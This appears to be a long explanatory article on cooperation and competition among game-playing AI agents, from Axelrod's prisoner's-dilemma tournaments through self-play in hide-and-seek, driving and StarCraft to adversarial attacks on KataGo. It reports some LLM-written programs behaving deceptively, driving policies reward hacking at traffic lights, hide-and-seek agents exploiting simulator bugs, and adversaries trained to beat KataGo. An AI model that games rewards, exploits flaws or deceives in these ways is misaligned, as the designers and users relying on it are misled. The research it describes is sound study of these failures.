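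A single program, DOWNING, could also change how the others ranked. It estimated how each opponent responded to its moves and chose whatever promised the best long-term score. It began by assuming that opponents didn't respond at all, so it defected in its first two rounds and provoked many of them. Against Tit for Tat, it learned that defection lowered its score, but it got stuck in low-scoring games with most of the other nice programs. DOWNING finished tenth, and Axelrod calculated that it would have won with 542 points if it had started with a more optimistic assumption.

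### Strategies that fix the ratio of the scores

In 2012 the physicist and computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which can force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores. The best-known kind is extortion. An extortioner might, for example, make sure that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always three times its opponent's gain. It needs to remember only the last round:

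| Last round (extortioner's move first) | Extortioner's gain over 1 | Opponent's gain over 1 | Own gain minus three times the opponent's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by 26, plus 1 only if the extortioner has just cooperated. The fourth column is therefore proportional to the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. In a long game those changes must average zero, because a rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. So the fourth column averages zero too, and the extortioner's average gain is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

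An opponent that always cooperates gets about 1.91 points a round, and the extortioner gets 3.73. The opponent can't do better by defecting, since lowering the extortioner's score also lowers its own. A player that simply adapts to raise its own score will therefore end up always cooperating.

Extortion works badly in a tournament, however. Tit for Tat ends up with nearly the same score as any opponent, while the extortioner's strategy forces a three-to-one split of the gains. Both can hold only if the gains are zero, so over a long game both players' average scores fall toward 1 point a round. The same happens when two extortioners play each other.

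Other zero-determinant strategies are generous. One, ZD-GTFT-2, ensures that when cooperation breaks down, its own payoff falls twice as far below the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 as its opponent's does. When Knight and colleagues added a set of strategies from an earlier tournament to the 1980 field, ZD-GTFT-2 came first, ahead of Borufsen's program, Generous Tit for Tat, and Tit for Tat. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

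### A team that sacrificed its own programs

In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs in a tournament held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's and took the top three places. Each program opened with a coded sequence of five to ten moves so that the team's programs could recognize each other. When two of them met, one then defected for the rest of the game while the other cooperated, which gave the chosen winner 5 points a round. Against other teams' programs, they defected to hold down their opponents' scores. Many of Southampton's other programs finished near the bottom.

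The same trick raised the joint score of Core War's handshakers, but it lowered the pair's joint score here, because a lone defection gives the two programs 5 points in total and mutual cooperation gives them 6. The arrangement made sense only because the prize went to the best single program rather than the team with the best average. A program built to lose on another's behalf violates Axelrod's assumption that each program plays for its own score.

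### Programs that read each other's code

Cooperation in these tournaments depends on later rounds in which players can reward or punish each other. In Axelrod's setting, players could not make binding commitments or know in advance what the other would do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game without either restriction, in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code before moving. He called a pair of programs a "program equilibrium" if neither player can gain by replacing only their own.

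His example works in a single round. The program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects if they are not. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1.

Replacing one's program here changes the other player's move, unlike switching from cooperation to defection in the ordinary one-shot game. Bad outcomes are also possible, because two programs that always defect are in equilibrium too.

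An exact comparison is fragile because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra space or comment. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but if each simulates the other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. His program cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each level of simulation has a chance of being the last, so the chain eventually ends, always in cooperation. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only with that same small probability.

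In Core War, access to code helps attackers. Programmers study published warriors for weaknesses, and scanners search for the opponent's instructions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates conditionally benefits when its opponent can see the condition, but one that always cooperates does not, because its code shows that defecting against it is safe.

### Language models as players

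Researchers have also had language models play the game move by move. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) checked whether three models understood the rules and could read the record of earlier rounds, then tested them against opponents that defected at different rates. Overall, the models cooperated more than people do, though their strategies varied even with the same instructions.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a series of evolutionary tournaments alongside classic strategies such as Tit for Tat. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents. These differences may not hold for later models from the same companies.

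The models also wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that the models reasoned about the game's likely length and the opponent's strategy, and argue that this reasoning helped determine the moves.

The other approach, used in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), is to have a model write a complete strategy before play starts, as Axelrod's entrants did. One advantage over move-by-move play is that researchers can inspect the strategy and run it against thousands of opponents without calling the model again.

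Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let the programs see each other's code, as in Tennenholtz's game. They tested whether models could predict what a program would do and classify its strategy. They also had models revise their programs over repeated games, both in pairs and in evolving populations. Some programs cooperated and some maximized their own payoff, but others were deceptive even though their code could be read. Making cooperation depend on the other program's code helps only if the reader correctly works out what that code does, and a language model can misread a program that an exact comparison would have rejected.

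### Reasoning or recall

The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of original strategic thought in language models, because it is probably the most discussed game in social science. Training data drawn from a large part of the internet will include accounts of Tit for Tat's victory, the reasons for it and Axelrod's advice. When a model cites the length of the game to explain a move, it may be reasoning about the game or repeating material from its training data.

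The differences in play between companies' models are evidence against the idea that the models only repeat the standard advice, since models trained on much the same public text might then be expected to play alike. But later training also shapes a model's manner, and a model trained to be agreeable may cooperate without calculating anything. The models' written explanations aren't enough to determine why they cooperate, because they may not describe what produced the moves.

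Changing the numbers would be a better test. Suppose a model knows that its opponent plays Tit for Tat and that each round has an even chance of being the last, so w = 1/2. With the usual payoffs, alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 6.67 points and steady cooperation is worth 6. If the payoff for a lone defection drops from 5 to 4, alternating is worth only 5.33, and steady cooperation is the best reply. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma and the famous advice is the same, so only a model that calculates, rather than reciting the advice, should change its play. Researchers could also disguise the game by renaming the moves and setting it in an unfamiliar story.

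Less familiar games offer another check. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models play 27 games against an exact equilibrium strategy. The best model chose a move consistent with the equilibrium almost every time and, as far as the researchers could measure, played as well as the equilibrium did. No model randomized its moves in the proportions the equilibrium required, though this made little difference to results in these games. The fame of Tit for Tat does not easily explain how well the best model played. The result shows that at least one model can find strong moves against a fixed opponent, but not whether the same model would cooperate with a partner because it had considered the effect on later rounds or because it was trained on text saying that cooperation wins.

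## Hide-and-seek and driving: tactics learned by self-play in simulated space

An agent that starts from random movements and trains by self-play has no accounts of its game to draw on, so any tactic it learns has to come from the rules, the rewards and the opponents it meets. Researchers have trained such agents in simulated physical worlds, where bodies and objects allow far more moves than a choice between cooperating and defecting.

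### Simulated wrestlers

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) set pairs of simulated bodies against each other in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The bodies were four-legged "ants" and humanoids with 17 powered joints. In Sumo, an agent won by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a round ring. The other contests were a race to opposite ends of a field, a game in which a runner had to get past a blocker, and a penalty shootout.

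The winner usually gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000. In Sumo, both wrestlers lost 1,000 points if they drew, so neither could gain by stalling.

An untrained humanoid can't stand up, so it would have learned almost nothing from rewards for the final result alone. The researchers also gave it small rewards at every step for basics such as standing and moving forward. They phased these out over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, leaving only the contest's own rewards.

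The humanoid wrestlers developed a stable stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. Blockers learned to raise a hand, and runners then learned to duck. In the shootout, the kicker moved quickly left and right before it shot, a feint that works only against a goalkeeper that has learned to respond to the kicker's movements, as this one had.

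The researchers gave no specific reward for ducking or feinting. When they kept the early rewards throughout training, the wrestlers learned only to stand and move toward the middle of the ring. Agents whose early rewards were phased out clearly beat them.

Newer systems use self-play for different parts of the learning. In *RoboStriker* (2026), humanoid boxers first learn basic movements, then learn tactics through self-play, including slipping a punch and countering. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) instead uses self-play to discover the basic movements.

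Bansal and colleagues also tested whether skills learned in Sumo wrestling carried over to another task. They exposed a humanoid trained in Sumo to gusts of simulated wind, which it had never encountered in training. Under the weakest gusts it lasted an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while a humanoid trained only to walk lasted 179. Under the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler had an advantage in this comparison because its training had included standing firm against pushes.

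### Why older opponents made better training partners

When Bansal and colleagues ran self-play by training each agent against the latest version of its opponent, one agent often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. An agent that loses whatever it does learns little about which of its actions were better.

An agent that trains only against the latest version of its opponent can forget how to beat tactics the opponent has dropped. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this forgetting and overfitting to a single opponent as well-known weaknesses of plain self-play.

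Bansal and colleagues' remedy was to pick opponents at random from earlier versions. If v is the number of the latest version, they drew the opponent's version uniformly between δv and v. With δ = 1 the agent always met the latest version, and with δ = 0 it could meet any version since the start. They then had Sumo agents trained in four different ways wrestle each other:

| Opponents during training | Humanoid win rate | Ant win rate |
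|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Training against the latest opponent worked worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best choice of opponent differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and gives its opponent no useful practice. The drone paper describes a later refinement that draws on all past opponents but picks the challenging ones more often.

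Practicing against its own past versions doesn't prepare an agent for every opponent. After long training, some wrestlers did well against their usual opponents but badly against agents from training runs that used different random numbers. Training three policies together, each against current and past versions of all three, produced much stronger humanoids but made little difference to the ants.

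### Hide-and-seek

Two years later, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, gave self-play agents objects to use (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with random walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. An agent could move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

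Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. At every later step, each hider got +1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. An agent lost 10 points for leaving the play area, but no reward depended directly on boxes or ramps.

The two sides' tactics developed in six stages:

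1. **Running and chasing.** Seekers learned to chase hiders that stayed in the open, and the chasing made it worthwhile for hiders to run away.
2. **Shelters.** After about 25 million games, hiders had an answer to the chase. They used the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, which shut the seekers out.
3. **Ramps.** After another 75 million games, seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter, climb it and jump in. A ramp had been of little use while the hiders were in the open.
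4. **Locked ramps.** About 10 million games later, hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
5. **Box surfing.** By 380 million games, seekers had found a way around the locked ramps. They brought a box to a ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. **Locked boxes.** Hiders responded by locking every box they weren't using before they built the shelter.

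Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. Locking the ramps had stopped seekers from moving them but not from climbing them. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last.

Such a sequence is an autocurriculum, a series of new tasks that competing agents create for each other as they adapt. The hiders' shelters gave the seekers a reason to learn to use ramps, so nobody had to design a task to teach that skill.

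A new defence didn't always restore the hiders' reward, which kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Larger teams could share the work. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

This teamwork doesn't involve a social dilemma, since all the hiders on a team receive the same reward and none can gain by letting another down. The six stages didn't require teams, because one-on-one games also produced all of them as long as the walls varied.

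### What the sequence depended on

The stages depended on the size of the training batches as well as on competition. In a timing test with the standard settings, the agents took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach the stage with locked ramps. When the researchers cut the batches of experience that the training algorithm learns from to a quarter of their standard size or less, the agents never reached that stage.

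Training also used a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic had information about the whole arena, while the agents could see only what was in front of them and not hidden. When the researchers restricted the critic to what each agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got beyond using ramps.

Games also went through fewer stages when the arena varied less. Without walls, games between teams of one to three reached only four stages, and one-on-one games reached two. In some of those runs, the hiders just ran away and carried boxes as shields.

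### Testing what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues compared competition with curiosity-driven exploration, in which agents are rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the simplest version, a situation reached N times earns 0.1/√N, so the first visit is worth 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01. When the count was based only on the boxes' positions, the agents moved the boxes a lot. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. A more sophisticated curiosity method did only slightly better when it used everything the agents could observe.

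The researchers concluded that competition, unlike curiosity, doesn't need someone to specify which details matter. But the rules of hide-and-seek already provide this kind of guidance, because boxes block sight and lock in place, and hiders get time to build. The amount of movement is also a crude measure of skill, since a hider in a finished shelter has no reason to move anything.

The researchers also retrained the agents on five new tasks. They compared these agents with others that had trained on curiosity and others that started from scratch.

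| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Predict how many boxes went each way after they disappear behind walls | Slightly worse than curiosity-trained agents |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
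| Construction From Blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had played hundreds of millions of games in which building shelters helped them win. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of what they had learned to be easily reused. An agent that learns to lock boxes around itself in one game does not necessarily learn to enclose things in general.

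Tests of agents from different stages support the same conclusion. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones on the two building tasks. Memory did seem to improve, since agents from the sixth stage scored 20 per cent higher on Lock and Return than agents from the first.

### Flaws in the simulator and the choice of objects

Baker and colleagues found that the agents were very good at exploiting small faults in the environment. Examples included box surfing and hiders fleeing the play area behind boxes. OpenAI's account of the project describes such behavior as quite common. Training reinforces clever tactics and exploited bugs alike, because the reward depends only on who can see whom.

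The fifth and sixth stages are a real example of attack and defence, but they depended on a quirk of the simulated physics, so the count of six stages does too. If agents could have pushed themselves only while touching the ground, box surfing would probably not have appeared, and hiders would have had no reason to lock every box.

The available objects and actions also limited the tactics. In a simpler arena where agents couldn't lock ramps, hiders pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. Baker and colleagues expected no further stages in the main game unless the environment changed. The autocurriculum seems to have stopped producing anything new, much as many of the evolutionary runs in Tierra did.

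Changing the rules can produce new tactics that are just as hard to predict. In one variant, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. But seekers could still be pushed during the preparation phase, when they couldn't move themselves, so the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with boxes.

### Learning to share the road

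Traffic is a mixed-motive game. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes had been in variants of zero-sum games, so it wasn't obvious that the method would work for driving.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained drivers in a simulator called Gigaflow without recordings of human driving. The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate a cost of less than $5 per million kilometers, which would put the whole run under $8,000.

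One neural network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, but each agent was rewarded only for its own results. Agents earned points for reaching their destinations and lost points for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The simulator varied the weights of these rewards from agent to agent, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. No agent could see another's destination or reward weights.

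The agents learned to alternate when lanes merged, to clear gridlock and to turn across oncoming traffic, although none of the rewards was for courtesy. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. After a billion steps of training, summed across all agents, only the cars on the right got through. After five billion, cars had begun to merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, every car reliably got through without crashing.

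The payoffs probably explain much of this. When two drivers approach the same gap, each does best by going first while the other waits, but going second is much better than crashing. So yielding is the best response to a driver who isn't going to stop, whereas cooperating is never the best response in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Drivers can therefore learn to yield even if they don't expect to meet again and can't punish each other.

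Sharing a network probably helped too. The cars had different goals and driving styles, but the same network processed every situation, so they could easily settle on common habits. Cooperators in Tierra similarly relied on a shared convention. A convention that works among copies of one network may fail with drivers who learned a different one.

### How good were the drivers?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single trained policy on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best previous result on each, although it had not trained on any of them and its rivals were specialists. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios on nuPlan and 187 in 44,097 on Waymax. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that five on Waymax and none on nuPlan were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Many of the others happened because a scenario began with two road users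 already overlapping. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of the collisions.

The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, but a simple driving model controlled the other cars, so they didn't respond as people would. They followed either the center of the lane or the path a human driver had taken. Each scenario lasted only 8 to 14 seconds. The results are good evidence that the policy can drive safely around unfamiliar traffic, but weaker evidence that it can negotiate a merge with a person.

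In Gigaflow itself, the trained agents averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents. The paper cites, for reference, a US driver average of about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because every road user in the simulation ran the same policy with settings that prioritized safety.

Simulator faults caused a different problem here than in hide-and-seek. Once the drivers rarely made mistakes, rare bugs accounted for most of the remaining incidents. The simulator counted some cars as having left the road because its map had gaps between lanes, some less than a millimeter wide. The researchers had to watch videos of incidents to tell driving mistakes from simulator faults.

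### Traffic rules and human drivers

A group at the University of Tartu had less success with similar training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used the map of a real city where they hope to deploy their system. Their policies fell short of Gigaflow's results on CARLA and Waymax, partly because of reward hacking at traffic lights, where the policies scored well in ways the designers hadn't intended. The rewards also gave the policies no reason to stop at stop signs, which hurt their results too.

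The second failure helps explain which rules self-play can discover. A driver has a reason to yield to crossing traffic because collisions are penalized, but the designers have to add a reason to stop at a stop sign on an empty road.

Some driving habits are also arbitrary, and a population of simulated drivers may settle on different ones than people do. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximize reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. It adds a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human behavior. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also combines self-play with human data.

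Other projects use no human demonstrations. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that penalizing departures from recorded driving ties a policy to that behavior and keeps self-play from exploring beyond it. *SHRED* (2026) also trains without demonstrations, but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different ways of moving and different rewards, whereas Gigaflow's road users all moved according to the same basic model.

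Gigaflow's policies drove somewhat like people, scoring 0.62 on a standard measure of realism, ahead of several methods that had learned from human data. But a policy can resemble human driving on average and still misread a driver who is waving it through. Putting these policies in a simulator with people driving the other cars would test directly for such mistakes.

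## StarCraft and Go: strong agents that lose to opponents trained against them

Gigaflow's drivers passed their tests among road users that were not trying to make them crash. In a competitive game, opponents benefit from finding an agent's weaknesses. AlphaStar in StarCraft II and KataGo in Go, two of the strongest game-playing programs, show that an agent trained through self-play can still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

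### Training against the whole record

Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the agent responds only to its latest version. In fictitious play, which G. W. Brown described in 1951, the agent responds instead to the record of all earlier choices.

Suppose the record contains a single rock. The best response is paper. Paper is still best against one rock and one paper, because it wins half the time and draws the other half. Once the record contains one rock and three papers, scissors averages 0.5 a round and paper only 0.25, so the player switches to scissors. The player's choices keep rotating, but more and more slowly, and the record approaches one-third of each move, which is the equilibrium. In every two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of all the choices in the record converges to an equilibrium, but the latest choice can still be as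 easy to beat as ever.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the idea to games with far too many strategies to list. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a random policy. In each round, reinforcement learning trains a new policy against a mixture of the existing ones. The new policy then plays all the others, and the results determine the next mixture. If the mixture always contains only the newest policy, PSRO reduces to repeated best responses, much like plain self-play. If the mixture weights all earlier policies equally, PSRO is a form of fictitious play. Digital Red Queen's training against past champions belongs to the same family of methods.

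### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, in real time and with much of the map hidden. Each player controls one of three races, which have different units and need different strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game.

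AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then learned from rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation policy. Without human examples, an agent that fights well on the ground would be unlikely to learn to use air units, because it would use them badly at first and lose more games.

The agents trained in a league of twelve learning agents and a growing collection of frozen players. Three of the twelve were main agents, one per race, which DeepMind wanted to make strong. A main agent played 35 per cent of its games against the current main agents, 50 per cent against past players of every type, and 15 per cent against old main agents that it could no longer beat and past exploiters.

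Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. If one was winning less than 20 per cent of its games, it practiced against earlier, easier versions of them. When it beat all three main agents more than 70 per cent of the time, or reached its time limit, the league stored a frozen copy and the exploiter started again from the imitation policy. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players, since their purpose was to expose weaknesses that the main agents would have to fix.

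The league chose past opponents by a rule called prioritized fictitious self-play. Agent A meets opponent B with probability

P(B) = f(A's win rate against B) / Σ f(A's win rate against C), summed over all candidates C

The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favors opponents that A tends to lose to. A larger p strengthens the preference. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favors opponents of about equal strength. The table shows how often A would meet each of three opponents under the two rules, with p = 2 in the first.

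| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal chances | f(x) = (1 − x)² | f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

If each opponent were equally likely to be chosen, A would play a third of its games against one it already beats nearly every time. An exploiter with a rare counter-strategy may be one opponent among hundreds, so an agent that maximizes its average win rate can keep losing to it with little effect on that average. The weighted rule also addresses this problem, because the agent keeps playing that exploiter until it learns to beat it.

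The full league trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. In smaller experiments, on one map and with one race, Vinyals and colleagues measured what the exploiters contributed:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance is the expected result when two populations each field their best mixture of players. It accounts for how easily the other side can exploit that mixture, and it improved far more than one would guess from the Elo ratings.

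Another comparison shows more clearly that agents with similar Elo ratings can differ greatly in how much they forget. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1519, close to the 1540 for self-play combined with prioritized opponents. But its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the combination. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether training against the current policy alone can reach top-level play in a simpler strategy game, and its title reports success. That would fit the AlphaStar ratings, but an agent this strong may still lose to an opponent trained to exploit it.

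In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. These counts exaggerate the difference, since exploiters probably appear in most possible groups of three. Even so, the main agents showed signs of real progress, because newer ones consistently beat older ones and the main exploiters became less successful as training went on.

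AlphaStar then played people anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, with limits on its speed. It reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races, above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. DeepMind (2019) said the maps and conditions were the same as for human players, although AlphaStar played on only four of the seven maps then in use. The version trained only by imitation had ranked above 84 per cent of players.

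The anonymity made the rating fairer but also protected AlphaStar, because opponents didn't know they were playing it and couldn't practice against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation in repeated play.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose a reason to expect fewer such problems among strong players. They argue that games people enjoy reward practice but also allow many styles of play. At middling levels, one style often counters another, so there are many cycles. There is less variety near the top, where the result depends mostly on skill, and at the very bottom, where players are trying to lose. A diagram with strength as its height and the number of cycling strategies as its width would look like a spinning top.

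In the strictest version, a game's strategies divide into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. The layers are largest in the middle and get smaller toward the top and bottom.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each player can use its early moves, on its own half of the board, to encode an identification number. Both players then look up the two numbers in a prearranged table of who should win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. Such a table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof applies to the wide middle of the spinning top and does not show whether the upper part is narrow.

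The evidence for narrowing comes from experiments. For most of the nine games they studied, the researchers built about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far ahead they looked and including some that tried to lose. They found the equilibrium mixture of all the players, set its members aside as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. The clusters were largest at intermediate levels of skill. However, the Go experiment used a board of only 3 × 3 points, and games designed for studying theory didn't always fit this pattern. In Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing as play improved.

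Records of human play also support this. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the most cycling among players rated between 1300 and 1700, and *JiangJun* (2023) found a spinning-top shape in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The account predicts that training should stop going in circles once the pool of opponents is large enough to cover the playing styles at the agent's current level, and that strong agents should need a smaller pool than mediocre ones. In the experiments, training with small pools did go in circles, while training with pools above a critical size nearly always led to the strongest strategy. The account also implies that a superhuman program should rarely lose to a player who does much worse against everyone else.

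### How a weak player beat KataGo

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) had already shown this weakness in simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, they took humanoid agents trained by self-play, including the kind that Bansal and colleagues had trained, kept their policies fixed, and trained opponents against them. The opponents won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Extra training protected a victim against one such opponent, but repeating the attack produced another. These humanoids were well below human ability, so they may have lost simply because they weren't very good.

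That explanation does not apply to KataGo, the strongest openly available program for Go, a game whose players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

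In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. These adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. They started from random play, faced early versions of KataGo first, and used KataGo's network to predict its replies during their search. They learned only from their own side of each game, so training did not push them to imitate KataGo's style.

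Training the first adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ended once both sides had passed, and the computer scoring rules gave KataGo no credit for areas that still contained enemy stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead, so the wins depended partly on the scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues added a restriction on passing, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

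They then repeated the attack against the restricted version. The new adversary used about 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation and found a weakness in the play itself. Against KataGo without the restriction, it did as follows:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

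At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million, it needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last figure comes from only 50 games and could be off by about 12 percentage points. Even so, more search clearly reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones, whereas a person would see the danger earlier.

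This explains how a weak player can win. The adversary only needs to know how to reach a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Human amateurs don't misjudge it, and they beat the adversary easily. Giving the adversary more than 600 search visits didn't help, which suggests that its success doesn't come from looking further ahead.

The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. In the strict layered model, all members of a cycle must belong to the same layer, which would put a superhuman program in the same layer as amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues had noted that real games don't divide so neatly, and their looser version compares whole clusters, so a single upset doesn't refute it. A defender could also say that KataGo is still far from perfect play, where the spinning top would narrow to a point. But then a program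 could be superhuman without having reached the narrow part, which makes the account much less useful in practice.

The spinning top more likely describes the strategies that people and ordinary programs tend to use. Neither the search programs in the experiments nor the human records came from a deliberate search for an odd strategy that beats a particular champion. Such a strategy can exist well above the skill level where ordinary players stop running into cycles.

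### People learned the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the tactic without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone.

Other human players adapted the tactic and used it against several other strong Go programs. The adversary program won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, because it had learned to predict KataGo's replies rather than theirs. An attacker may therefore need a copy of one program to find a weakness, but not copies of the other programs to use it against them.

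### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of its games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks that had much more of this training. They also tried two other defences: alternating for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, and using a different type of neural network. The table gives the results of new attacks on each defence.

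| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
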